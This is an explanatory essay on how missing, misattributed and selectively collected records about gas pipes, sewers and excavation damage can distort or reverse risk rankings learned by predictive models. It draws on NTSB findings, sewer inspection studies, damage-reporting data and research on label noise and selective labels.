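In January 2024 two gas explosions, three days and 0.7 miles apart, killed one person and destroyed three homes in Jackson, Mississippi. The NTSB's *Atmos Energy Corporation Natural Gas-Fueled Home Explosions and Fires* (2026) traced both to compression couplings, fittings that join and seal two pipes. Shifting clay soil had gradually pulled the service lines partly out of their couplings.

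Atmos Energy, the operator, knew that this kind of soil threatened couplings but did not know where most of the couplings were. It had no installation records for about 63% of the service lines in its Mississippi division (some 193,000 of 306,387), including the two that leaked. Atmos had acquired old networks from other companies, and federal rules did not require operators to keep installation records until the mid-1970s. The gaps are therefore probably concentrated among old pipes and pipes acquired from certain companies.

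Under its own procedures, Atmos did not specially search for missing records or dig to obtain data. Staff filled in gaps when routine work revealed the facts. Records will therefore tend to be better for pipes that have needed repairs than for pipes that have never leaked. British crews similarly corrected entries after a pipe failed.

Atmos's risk model divided the network into 2,000-foot squares and scored each one. It gave extra weight to assets with no installation year, which raised the score. This was more cautious than filling the empty field with a reassuring guess. But if nearly two-thirds of the lines lack data, the extra weight cannot show which of them are the most dangerous. The NTSB said in the announcement of its findings, *Unrepaired Leaks Led to Natural Gas Pipeline Explosions in Mississippi* (2026), that the incomplete records had limited Atmos's ability to identify high-risk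 infrastructure.

The NTSB compared the model's scores with the 182 hazardous leaks that Atmos repaired in Jackson in 2023. Few of those leaks, and neither of the accident sites, were in squares that the model rated as high risk. The board published the comparison as a map and did not calculate what share of the leaks or of the network lay in those squares, so it is hard to tell whether the model did better than chance. The board's reasons for the poor performance included missing data and the type of model, which produced relative scores instead of the probability estimates the board wanted.

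Better records might have improved the ranking, but Atmos already knew about the two leaks that caused the explosions. It had graded them as nonhazardous and left them unrepaired for at least eight weeks. The board gave this as the probable cause and listed the inadequate integrity programme as a contributing factor.

A leak's grade can change over time. About 15% of the leaks that Atmos knew of on the day of the first explosion moved to a higher grade before the company repaired them. If a database keeps only the first grade, a model will learn that these leaks were harmless. If staff overwrite the first grade with the latest one, the model cannot learn how long a leak takes to become dangerous.

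The codes for repaired parts can also omit a part's design. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Atmos found and repaired 2,206 leaks in Jackson, 403 of them from mechanical fittings or couplings. It identified 78 of these as "Dresser", the make of coupling involved in both explosions. Those two couplings had a seal-only design, which does nothing to stop the pipe from pulling out. Atmos did not indicate whether all the other Dresser couplings had the same design, so a model given only the brand name could not identify which ones to replace.

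### Inspection grades as labels

Most pipes do not fail during the years a data set covers, so utilities often use inspection grades as labels instead of failures. To grade a sewer, a crew drives a camera through the pipe and an inspector enters a code for each visible defect. A formula then converts the codes into a condition class. In the method applied to sewers in Braunschweig, Germany, the formula multiplies each defect's severity by its length, adds the results and divides by the length of the pipe. Three thresholds divide the scores into four classes, from class 1, the best, to class 4, which needs urgent work. Some serious defects determine the class directly. For example, a complete collapse always puts the pipe in class 4.

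*The consistency of visual sewer inspection data* (Dirksen, Clemens and colleagues, 2011) estimates that sewer inspectors miss a defect about 25% of the time and report one that is not there in only a few percent of cases. The estimates are based on examination results from inspectors' courses, data from daily practice and repeated readings of the same reports.

*Evaluation of uncertainties in sewer condition assessment* (Caradot, Rouault and colleagues, 2017) examines how such errors affect a pipe's final class. Braunschweig had inspected many of its sewers twice, usually eight to ten years apart. The researchers kept only the 891 pairs of inspections made within three years of each other, in which real deterioration should be small, and left out pipes that the city had repaired. The two inspections gave different classes in more than a third of the pairs. In 31 pairs, one inspection put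 the pipe in the best class and the other in the worst.

A disagreement shows that at least one inspection was wrong, but not which one. The researchers assumed that the two inspections were independent and had the same error rates. They then searched for the error rates and the true number of pipes in each class that would reproduce the observed pairs of results.

| True class | Share of pipes | Rated correctly | Rated too good | Rated too bad |
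|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 52.7% | 84.5% | – | 15.5% |
| 2 | 11.3% | 58.8% | 14.2% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 23.9% | 70.1% | 19.4% | 10.5% |
| 4 (worst) | 12.2% | 79.1% | 20.9% | – |

Out of 1,000 pipes, about 122 are really in the worst class. Inspectors recognise about 97 of these and miss 25, but they also put about 45 better pipes in the worst class, for a total of 142. This total is fairly close to the truth because the two kinds of error partly cancel. Caradot and his co-authors concluded that a city can use the grades to judge the overall condition of its network. The cancellation does not help a city choose individual pipes to repair, since only 68% of those rated worst belong in that class and the 25 missed pipes may go without repair.

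The estimates are less certain than they appear in the table. The calculation has 15 unknowns and only ten equations, so different combinations of error rates can fit the data equally well. The researchers ran the search 50 times from random starting points, and every run reproduced the pairs exactly. Across the runs, the estimated share of class 2 pipes rated correctly had a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for class 4. Two inspections can also agree and both be wrong. For example, a camera cannot detect a hollow in the soil outside the pipe, so a second camera inspection would miss it too.

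Disagreement also varies between cities. Caradot and colleagues cite another German city where over half of the sewers changed class between inspections, and a Portuguese study of 25 km of large sewers in which a quarter did. The Portuguese inspectors were highly consistent on the most severe defects.

An inspector who misses a quarter of the defects in every kind of pipe makes random errors. The Braunschweig study assumed one set of error rates for all pipes, so it cannot show whether inspectors miss more defects in some kinds of sewer. It mentions factors that could cause structured error, including the inspector's skill, the lighting, how well the pipe was cleaned and the camera's resolution. If a city filmed one district with old cameras and another with new ones, the first district could seem to be in better condition only because fewer of its cracks were visible.

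Researchers can count how many defects inspectors miss by testing them on specimens with known defects. *Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Fatigue Cracking* reports 30 hands-on inspections of cracked steel bridge specimens. The detection rate was correlated with temperature, time spent on the inspection, and the inspector's experience and training. If a bridge agency always inspects one region in winter and another in spring, the miss rates in the two regions may differ even if the bridges are identical. The researchers also fitted curves relating a crack's length to the chance that an inspector would find it, and determined the lengths at which inspectors found 50% and 90% of cracks. Because inspectors miss short cracks more often, a report that lists no cracks is stronger evidence that long cracks are absent than that short ones are.

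### Which events enter an incident database

Inspectors choose which pipe or bridge to examine, but an incident database includes an event only if its rules cover it and somebody decides to report it. Suppose employers must report an injury only if it keeps the worker at home for more than seven days. Two depots each have 100 injuries a year. One gives injured staff desk work, so it reports only 10 injuries, while the other has no desk work to offer and reports 30. A model trained on these reports would estimate the second depot's injury risk at three times the first's. If the regulator later raised the threshold to fourteen days, both depots would appear safer even if the injuries themselves had not changed.

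The Common Ground Alliance, an industry association, runs the Damage Information Reporting Tool (DIRT), a database of damage to buried pipes and cables in the United States and Canada. Anyone planning to dig is supposed to notify a call centre, which alerts the owners of nearby lines. Each owner then sends a worker, called a locator, to mark the lines on the ground with paint or flags. In 2025 the database received 221,717 unique damage reports, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Underground Utility Damage Worsened in 2025*.

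Reporting rules vary. Washington State law requires damage to be reported within 45 days. Accredited members of the Common Ground Alliance's Damage Prevention Institute must report all the damage they know of, but the alliance only encourages them to report near misses. Many other companies report voluntarily. The number of reports can therefore rise because more companies take part, even if no more pipes are hit. The alliance also publishes a statistically modelled index of damage, which rose from 96.7 in 2024 to 102 in 2025 (2022 = 100).

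Telecommunications, cable television and natural gas lines accounted for 87% of the 2025 damage reports, according to Compact Equipment's *Common Ground Alliance Publishes New Damage Reporting Data*. Washington's figures suggest that reporting habits may explain part of that share. In the Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission's *2025 End of Year Analysis*, 1,236 of the state's 2,706 reports concerned gas lines and only 76 concerned water pipes. Owners of buried lines filed 86% of the reports, including 80% from gas and telecommunications companies. Excavators filed 13%, even though every strike on a buried line involves an excavator.

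If a water company repairs a broken pipe without filing a report, the strike will probably be missing from the database. Water pipes may also have few recorded strikes because diggers hit them less often, and it is impossible to tell from the reports alone which explanation is right. If water companies seldom report, a model that predicts where digging is dangerous will underestimate the danger around water pipes, especially where there is no gas or telecommunications company to file reports.

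The opposite error is to count one event several times. The Common Ground Alliance's *Damage Information Reporting Tool (DIRT) User's Guide* (2024) calls for a separate report on each damaged line, so a digger that cuts a gas pipe and a cable produces two reports. An excavator and a pipe owner may also report the same strike independently. The street address and nearest intersection can help the alliance recognise such duplicates, but both fields are optional. A strike in open country may have neither, so duplicates there could be harder to remove than in a town. The number of events that both parties reported can help to estimate how many neither reported.

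Definitions also affect the counts. The guide defines damage as any impact or exposure that requires a repair, including a repair to a pipe's protective coating. If a drill scrapes a coating in March but the pipe doesn't leak until September, the reporter enters the September date and the code "previous damage". A model trained to find the riskiest months for digging will then learn from the wrong month. The choice of date affects annual totals too. Washington's regulator now selects reports by submission date to include late ones that it might once have left out. Such a change can make damage appear to rise between two years with the same number of strikes.

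### Locator error or a wrong map

In the DIRT data for 2025, reporters attributed 14.2% of damage to locators who failed to mark a line and 9.2% to locators who marked it in the wrong place. Neither of the two codes for incorrect maps was among the ten most common causes. The tenth accounted for 2.2% of damage, so the two map codes together covered less than 4.4%.

Washington's report shows a similar imbalance. When a line had not been marked, reporters blamed the locator 201 times and incorrect records or maps 52 times. Inaccurate marks accounted for 8% of all damage, or roughly 216 reports. Reporters blamed the locator in 172 of these, which leaves about 40 for every other cause, including wrong maps.

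Incorrect maps and locator error are easy to confuse as causes, because a locator who follows a wrong map will mark the wrong place. Under the Common Ground Alliance's guide, reporters should consider the other locating causes before locator error and choose incorrect maps instead if the map was at fault. The alliance's *Damage Information Reporting Tool Root Cause Determination Flow Chart* (2025) also puts the question of whether the maps documented the line properly before the question about the locator.

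However, the reporter can follow this rule only if they know the map was wrong. Someone must measure the exposed pipe and compare its position with the map, which a repair crew may have no reason to do. An excavator usually sees only that the paint was in the wrong place. The Common Ground Alliance's *The State of Damage Prevention* describes utility records as often inaccurate or incomplete and largely unavailable to excavators and locators. The alliance believes that better maps would help locators work faster and more accurately, which is hard to see from the cause codes alone.

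Reporters in Washington do not always follow the coding instructions. They chose "root cause not listed", which requires a comment, 426 times, but the Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission found that many comments were empty or described a listed cause. The commission also complains about "improper excavation practice not listed above", which requires no comment and is the most common choice in its category, with 237 reports.

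Nobody knows how many of the 373 locator errors in Washington began with a wrong map. If a quarter did, the number of failures due to maps would rise from 52 to about 145, not counting any recorded under other codes. This would matter to a utility deciding whether to retrain its locators or resurvey its pipes. A model trained on the recorded causes would favour retraining, but the retrained locators would still be using the wrong maps.

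Even careful reporters can obscure a record error, because the categories overlap. If a digger in the street had hit the Youngstown service line, the obvious cause would have been the false entry from 2015, and both "incorrect facility records/maps" and "abandoned facility" would seem to fit. The guide lists active lines that the records show as abandoned under "abandoned facility". That code comes first in the flow chart, so a reporter working through it in order could choose it. The actual explosion might not enter the database at all, because the crew cut the pipe with a saw in a basement and the guide defines excavation as the movement of earth.

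Each DIRT report allows only one root cause, which the guide describes as the point where a change in behaviour could reasonably be expected to prevent the event. Youngstown had several such points. The gas company could have checked the disconnection in 2015, and the contractor could have asked about the pipe before anyone cut it.

Reporters also have to choose early. Washington allows 45 days for a report, while the NTSB took more than fourteen months to publish its account of Youngstown. Most strikes are much simpler and need no long investigation. For the others, the guide allows authorised users to revise an entry, but the first guess stays in the data unless someone does.

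## Why structured error can reverse a risk ranking

A model trained on records estimates the recorded failure probability r(x), while a utility needs the true one, η(x). If the error rates are the same for every asset, the predictions are wrong but the assets still rank in the same order. A dangerous pipe can rank below a safe one when the error rates differ between assets.

### What constant error rates do

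The recorded probability depends on the true one, the miss rate ρ1(x) and the false-record rate ρ0(x):

r(x) = ρ0(x) + (1 − ρ0(x) − ρ1(x)) η(x).

If the two rates are constant, ρ0 cancels when we compare two pipes, a and b:

r(a) − r(b) = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) (η(a) − η(b)).

As long as the rates sum to less than one, the factor in front is positive, so the riskier pipe also looks riskier. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) show this in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* and determine how far it extends to rates that vary. A sum above one would reverse the ranking, but only if the log contained failure records for a larger share of sound pipes than of broken ones.

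Record errors can distort calibration even when they preserve the ranking. Suppose one pipe has a true risk of 5% a year and another has 1%, with a miss rate of 20% and a false-record rate of 1%. The recorded probabilities are then 4.95% and 1.79%. The first is almost right because the missing and false records happen to nearly cancel out. The second is about 80% too high, so the riskier pipe appears less than three times as dangerous as the other, when it is actually five times as dangerous.

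This matters whenever a utility acts on a threshold. Menon and his co-authors consider the case where a pipe's miss rate and false-record rate both equal f. A true risk above a threshold t then corresponds to a recorded risk above t + f(1 − 2t). At t = 50% the correction disappears, so a program that only has to decide whether failure is more likely than not can tolerate error rates that vary from pipe to pipe, provided each pipe's two rates are equal and below one half. This result is of little use to a water company, because hardly any main has an even chance of breaking this year, and crews forget to log breaks far more often than they record breaks that didn't happen. If the threshold is 2% and f is 1%, the correct cut-off for recorded risk is 2.96%, and it changes with f.

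### When failures are missing from one group

The simplest structured error is pure under-recording, in which the log contains no false failures but some real ones are missing. Writing c(x) for the capture probability, 1 − ρ1(x), the formula shrinks to

r(x) = c(x) η(x).

Suppose pipe a is riskier than pipe b. Their order reverses when c(b)/c(a) exceeds η(a)/η(b). For example, if pipe a has five times the risk of pipe b, it ranks below pipe b only if its failures are less than one-fifth as likely to be logged.

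In an invented example, a network has 10,000 pipe segments: 2,000 are old and fail at 5% a year, and 8,000 are newer and fail at 1%. That makes 180 failures a year, and crews don't log 84 of them. The table compares two ways of losing 84 reports.

| | Old segments | Newer segments |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| True failures in a year | 100 (5.0%) | 80 (1.0%) |
| Recorded, if the 84 are missing evenly | 53 (2.7%) | 43 (0.5%) |
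| Recorded, if all 84 are missing from old segments | 16 (0.8%) | 80 (1.0%) |

If the gaps in the log are spread evenly across segments, the old segments still look five times worse than the newer ones. If the gaps are all on old segments, the newer ones look slightly worse, even though the log contains 96 failures in both cases.

Suppose the utility can replace 2,000 segments, and that a replaced segment does not fail. If it follows the first ranking, it replaces the old segments and avoids 100 expected failures a year. If it follows the second, it replaces 2,000 of the newer ones and avoids 20. Choosing segments at random would avoid 36, so the utility would do better with no model than with the second ranking.

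The example is extreme because it assumes that crews log every failure on newer pipes and only 16% of those on old ones. If 60 reports were missing from the old segments instead of 84, their recorded rate would be 2%, and they would still rank first. The two groups tie at 80 missing reports. Smaller differences in risk are easier to reverse. A pipe with a 1.2% risk ranks below one with a 1% risk once its capture probability is less than about 83% of the other's. But that reversal hardly matters, since the two risks differ by only 0.2 expected failures per hundred segments.

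A ranking can contain thousands of small reversals and remain useful. Errors do more harm when a large group of dangerous assets has much less reliable records than the rest. It's hard to say how common that is. Washington's damage database contains about sixteen times as many strikes on gas lines as on water pipes, and nobody knows how much of that gap is due to reporting.

### What the records alone cannot settle

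The recorded failure rate is only the product of the true failure rate and the probability that a failure is logged. A recorded rate of 0.8% could come from pipes that fail at a rate of 5% and have 16% of their failures logged, or from pipes that fail at a rate of 0.8% and have every failure logged. Both produce the same data, so the true rate is not identifiable from the failure log alone, and no analysis of that log can distinguish a safe asset from a badly logged one.

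The same difficulty arises with road accidents, which are under-reported to different degrees in town and country. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) mentions them as an example of the bias and describes the general problem as fundamentally hard when only the observed count is known. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which covers detecting harm to particular groups from the reports people file, notes that a group's rates of true and false reporting cannot be estimated directly from those reports, but its method needs assumptions only about how each group's reporting compares with the average. A relative assumption is also enough for a pipe ranking when the only error is under-recording. An engineer who has good reason to believe that crews under-record old and new pipes at the same rate can trust the order without knowing that rate.

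A weaker assumption, that the capture probability is at least some floor m, puts the true rate between r and r/m. With a floor of 10%, the old segments in the reversed example could fail at anything from 0.8% to 8%, and the newer ones at 1% to 10%. These ranges overlap too much to show which group is riskier. A floor of 80% gives 0.8% to 1% for the old segments and 1% to 1.25% for the newer ones, which wrongly ranks the newer segments as riskier because the true capture probability for old pipes was 16%, well below the floor. The range is reliable only if the floor is correct, and the floor has to come from a source other than the log. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) applies bounds of this kind to databases of AI incidents, where the range widens as the unreported share grows.

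The larger the difference between two groups' recorded rates, the more their capture probabilities must differ for the true order to be the opposite. If one group's recorded rate is five times another's, its capture probability must be more than five times as high too. That is impossible if both capture probabilities are above 20%.

Extra information can sometimes separate how often incidents happen from how often people report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses repeated reports of the same incident in New York City. If several residents report each fallen tree in one neighbourhood but rarely more than one does in another, the second neighbourhood probably has more fallen trees that nobody reports. The method works only for incidents that the city inspected, because only inspectors establish which reports describe the same incident.

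### Why more data and ordinary tests do not help

Random error mostly reduces precision, and a utility can make up the loss by collecting records for longer. If 84 of a year's 180 failures are missing evenly from the records, the utility needs almost two years to log as many failures as complete records would show in one.

When the error is structured, collecting more years of data makes the wrong ranking more likely. Failure counts fluctuate, and with expected counts of 16 and 80, there is roughly a one in five chance in any single year that the old segments will show the higher rate, which is the correct order. After ten years of the same logging habits, that chance falls to about 3 in 1,000, because the fluctuations average out but the missing reports are never recovered. A more flexible model has the same problem, because it only fits r(x) more closely.

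Developers normally train a model on part of the data and test how well it predicts the rest, but this won't reveal the mistake if both parts come from the same log, because old pipes are under-recorded in both. The table compares a correct model, which ranks all old segments first, with a reversed one, which ranks all newer segments first. AUC, a standard measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed segment scores above a randomly chosen intact one, with ties counting as half.

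| | Correct model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures in its top 2,000 | 16 of 96 | 20 of 96 |
| AUC against the records | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True failures in its top 2,000 | 100 of 180 | 20 of 180 |
| AUC against the truth | 0.68 | 0.32 |

A developer who relied on the records would choose the reversed model. More generally, Menon and colleagues point out that the scores that maximise AUC on corrupted labels are those that follow the recorded order, whatever the true order is. Testing on a later year doesn't help if crews still log failures in the same way.

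Random errors in a test set are much less dangerous than structured ones. Suppose one program answers 95% of yes-or-no cases correctly and another answers 85% correctly, but a clerk has flipped 20% of the test labels at random. The programs will appear to be right 77% and 71% of the time. Both scores are too low, but the better program still scores higher. Structured errors can instead make scores too high, because a model that has learned the pattern of errors is marked correct when it repeats them. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, citing earlier work by Northcutt and colleagues, notes that measuring performance against noisy labels can substantially overstate accuracy on clean data.

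### Errors in features and exposure

So far the asset data have been correct and only the failure records wrong. Random errors in a feature usually make its effect look smaller, because they mix the groups. If a utility's database lists a quarter of the old segments as new, regardless of their condition, the recorded failure rates are 5% for old segments and 1.2% for new ones, so a fivefold difference looks about fourfold.

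Errors can also exaggerate a difference in risk, which statisticians call bias away from zero. Suppose crews correct the installation date whenever they dig up a broken pipe, as reviewers for Britain's HSE suspected they did with gas mains. The misdated segments that failed then move back into the "old" group, while the misdated segments still intact stay in the "new" group. The database lists 1,525 old segments with 100 failures and 8,475 new ones with 80, so the old segments look seven times as risky instead of five. Correcting only the failed segments makes this comparison less accurate, even though each correction improves the database. Errors can also shift an effect from one feature to another. If age is badly recorded and material is not, a model will attribute some of the effect of age to cast iron.

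Errors in recorded pipe length compound errors in failure logging. For example, old pipes might have a true failure rate of 5% and newer ones 1%. If removed pipes are still on the map and inflate the recorded length of old main by 60%, the apparent rate for old pipes falls to about 3.1%, still above the rate for newer ones. If crews also log only 30% of failures on old pipes, the apparent rate falls to 0.94%, just below the 1% for newer pipes.

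### Experiments with random wrong labels

Most experiments on wrong labels use pictures or text. Researchers start with labels they trust, corrupt a chosen share of them, train a model and test it on clean labels. Uniform noise replaces a label with any other class at random, while class-dependent noise makes particular wrong classes more likely. Both count as random error here, while feature-dependent noise counts as structured error.

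Deep networks can tolerate a lot of random label error. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and test accuracy stayed above 90%. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, about ten of them are right by chance, so the true digit gets about 11 labels and each of the others gets about 10. That small lead is enough if there are plenty of examples, and they found that such training requires a larger data set.

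In theory, the limit is the point where the correct label is no longer the most common one. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy, given enough data, if errors are spread evenly across the other classes and affect less than (K − 1)/K of the labels, where K is the number of classes. This limit is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. Concentrated errors lower it. According to Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, the limit is 50% for any number of classes when all the wrong labels of a class go to one other class.

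Two studies used data closer to a table of assets. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), researchers randomly flipped up to 35% of the yes-or-no labels given to TabPFN, a neural network for tables, and AUC did not fall. The formula predicts this for a ranking, because flipping 35% of both kinds of label shrinks every difference to 30% of its size without changing its sign. But tolerance depends on the model too. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) describes programs that identify viruses from fragments of their genomes. A neural network became erratic at much lower error rates than a random forest, which averages many decision trees and whose predictions began to diverge only when about 75% of the labels were likely to be wrong.

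*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) compares the hidden layers of image networks trained with clean labels and with randomly corrupted ones. In large networks, corrupted labels raised test error even though the hidden layers were almost equally informative. Most of the loss appeared to come in the last step before the answer.

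The direction of random errors matters as well as their number. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a text model to make choices such as which department should handle a customer's message. With clean labels on its 2,818 training examples, the model was right 86.9% of the time. In one set of runs they replaced labels with any wrong option, and in another run with the option that clean models most often confused with the right one.

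| Wrong labels in training | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 10%, any wrong option | −0.2 |
| 20%, any wrong option | −3.4 |
| 40%, any wrong option | −8.7 |
| 20%, the most confusable option | −7.4 |

With 20% of the labels wrong, consistent confusion did more than twice as much harm as scattered mistakes. Khan and Misri estimate that the 2,818 examples were then as useful as about 455 clean ones, compared with about 1,098 when the errors were scattered. They ran each noisy setting only once, and they used the test items to help choose the confusable options, which may exaggerate the gap. The consistent wrong labels were both plausible and concentrated on one option, so the experiment cannot show which property caused the harm.

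Calibration also worsened. The clean models' confidence was 6.6 points above their accuracy. With 20% of labels randomly corrupted, confidence was 12.3 points below accuracy, and with 40% it was 24.3 points below. Part of that shift may come from the final calibration step, which used the same corrupted labels.

### Experiments with structured wrong labels

Oyen and colleagues looked for the most harmful pattern of label errors by generating points in a plane from up to ten overlapping classes and varying which ones were mislabeled. The worst pattern was to mislabel the clearest cases, those farthest from any boundary between classes, and give each the most likely wrong class. Accuracy dropped significantly with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong, whereas uniform noise at those rates had little effect. The missing failures in the pipe example are similar because they all come from the group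 where failures were most expected.

On photographs, the difference was smaller and less regular. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, and tested several training methods designed to cope with wrong labels. With 20% of labels wrong, class-dependent and feature-dependent noise gave similar results. With 40% wrong and two possible wrong classes, MixUp reached 86.3% accuracy under class-dependent noise and 78.3% under feature-dependent noise. With 60% wrong and a single wrong class, accuracy was instead lower under class-dependent noise, because when most cats are labeled "dog" and no other wrong label competes, a model learns to label cats as dogs. CleanLab, which removes suspicious examples, scored 21.7% under class-dependent noise and 32.1% under feature-dependent noise.

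Structured errors can differ greatly in how much harm they do, even at the same error rate. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) compared two sources of wrong labels for the image dataset CIFAR-10. In an existing benchmark, imperfect classifiers had labelled clean pictures, while in the new one, better classifiers labelled pictures degraded by, for example, visual noise or low contrast. The learner then trained on the original pictures with these labels. At error rates near 10% and 20%, the two sources were about equally harmful. Near 48%, the training method Co-Teaching scored 65.8% on the existing benchmark but only 43% to 45% on two of the new settings. Plain training fell much less, from 63.3% to between 59% and 61%.

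The reason seems to be that degraded pictures tend to get the same wrong label. With heavy visual noise, the share of pictures labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only about a quarter of the pictures with that label were frogs. Co-Teaching discards examples that the model fits badly, on the assumption that wrong labels are hard to learn. But a repeated error is easy to learn, so the method can keep pictures wrongly labelled "frog" and discard correctly labelled ones. A utility that cleaned its records by deleting the surprising ones would run the same risk, because it could mistake a rare logged failure on an old pipe for an error.

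*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports results from published papers and its own tests, which show that the structure of the errors alone does not determine the damage. The table gives test accuracy for DivideMix and RoLR, two methods that partly replace suspicious labels with the model's predictions. CIFAR-100 is a harder image dataset with 100 classes.

| Wrong training labels | DivideMix, CIFAR-10 | DivideMix, CIFAR-100 | RoLR, CIFAR-10 | RoLR, CIFAR-100 |
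|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, uniform | 94.4% | 74.2% | 95.7% | 74.6% |
| 40%, one wrong class | 92.1% | 52.3% | 92.8% | 76.1% |
| 40%, feature-dependent | 95.1% | 76.1% | 93.7% | 77.2% |
| 40%, made by people | 89.2% | 55.2% | 92.3% | 62.3% |

Artificial feature-dependent noise did no more damage than swapping each class for one other class. On CIFAR-100 it did slightly less damage than uniform noise, but its noise rate was also lower. Human labelling mistakes did more damage than artificial feature-dependent noise in all four columns, by up to 21 points. Without any special method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with human errors fell from 88.8% when 9% of the labels were wrong to 67.7% when 40% were wrong.

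Human errors probably have patterns that artificial errors lack. Evidence from medical imaging is consistent with this. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on seven data sets and found that performance declined substantially when error rates were high or the errors came from real clinical labelling.

These experiments only partly support the theory. They mostly measure how often a model picks the right class, usually with error rates of 10% or more, while a pipe model has to rank assets that almost never fail. They also don't include a contractor who files no paperwork. They do show that the error rate alone is a poor predictor of how much harm the errors cause.

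### When a pattern does no harm

If every asset's score is wrong by the same amount, the order stays the same. A sewer inspector who grades every pipe one class worse than it is still ranks the worst pipes first, except that pipes in the two worst classes get the same grade. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that, for models trained on ratings, a uniform shift in the training ratings barely changed performance on clean ratings, while random errors steadily reduced it.

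Error that depends on the features can also leave a ranking unchanged. Suppose 5% of old pipes and 1% of newer ones fail, and crews log 90% of the failures on old pipes but only 50% on newer ones. The recorded rates are then 4.5% and 0.5%, so the old pipes look nine times worse instead of five, but they still rank first. Menon and colleagues prove that the order also survives under a set of conditions suited to human judgement, in which errors are most frequent for cases whose true odds are closest to even and become rarer as the answer becomes clearer. An inspector who hesitates over borderline cracks may come close to meeting these conditions, but there is no reason to expect a contractor's filing habits to meet them.

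Structured error can lead to better decisions than evenly spread error. Suppose the utility replaces every segment with a recorded risk above 3%. If 84 failures are missing evenly across the segments, the old segments have a recorded risk of 2.7% and the utility replaces none of them. If 80 failures are missing, all from newer segments, the old segments' recorded risk is their true 5% and the utility replaces them all.

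The effect of the error also depends on how the ranking is used. If capture probability differs between districts but not within them, a citywide list will rank places in districts with better records too high. A separate list for each district will still be in the right order, so the error will affect only how the city divides its budget between districts.

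## How predictions decide which errors stay hidden

A utility often uses its risk ranking to choose which assets to inspect and which to replace. The inspection results then become the labels for the next model. If a model wrongly rates a district as safe, the utility sends fewer crews there and is less likely to find the defects that would show the rating is wrong.

### Labels that exist only where someone looked

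A sewer gets a condition grade only if a crew sends a camera through it. Such grades are selective labels, meaning labels that exist only for cases someone chose to examine. The name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), and the standard example is bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can fail to return to court, so nobody learns what the jailed defendants would have done. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long known a similar problem as verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to some patients.

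Many databases have no separate value for "not inspected". *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as Y = ZY\*, where Y\* is the true label and Z is 1 if someone looked and 0 otherwise. Y is therefore 0 both for a sound sewer and for a cracked one that no crew has filmed.

In a hypothetical city, a crew lifts the manhole covers on 1,000 clay sewers and films only the 100 where it sees broken pieces of pipe. It finds 60 defective sewers. Another 45 of the 900 unfilmed sewers are also defective, so the true defect rate is 10.5%. A model trained only on the filmed sewers learns a rate of 60%, and one that treats the unfilmed sewers as sound learns 6%. Testing on the filmed sewers won't expose the first model's error, because a model that predicts 60% for every sewer looks perfectly calibrated there, even though its prediction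 is nearly six times too high for the city as a whole. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) traces this difficulty to test data that come from the same decision system people hope to improve.

The crew also knew about the broken pieces, but the model could not take them into account because nobody entered them in the database. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that ignoring such hidden information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading tests. Without further assumptions, the records show only that between 6% and 96% of the sewers are defective, since the 900 unfilmed ones could all be sound or all be cracked.

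An exact estimate requires two assumptions. Among sewers with the same recorded features, the choice of which to film must be unrelated to their true condition, and every kind of sewer must have some chance of being filmed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because people never select the cases they find obvious. If engineers are sure that new plastic pipe is sound and never film it, the records will contain no inspections that could show they are wrong.

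*The Selective Labels Problem* offers a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. To apply it to sewers, suppose a city randomly assigns 1,000 sewers to each of two inspectors. The first films 400 and the second films 200. The model picks the 200 it rates riskiest from the first inspector's 400, and the city compares the number of defects in them with the number the second inspector found. All of these sewers were filmed, so every outcome in the comparison is known. But the model can choose only from sewers that the first inspector thought worth filming, so the test cannot show whether the model would find defects that both inspectors overlook.

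### Two districts with the same defect rate

Suppose 10% of the sewers are defective in each of two large districts, North and South. Past inspections found 12 defects in North and 8 in South. Each year the city films 100 sewers it has not filmed before, all in the district with more recorded defects. On average, it finds 10 defects a year in North and none in South, so after five years the expected totals are 62 and 8. North's share of the recorded defects has risen from 60% to 89%.

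The inspections are still useful, because 100 of them would find about 10 defects in either district. But the city would cause harm if it treated the records as a measure of condition and gave North nearly eight times South's repair budget.

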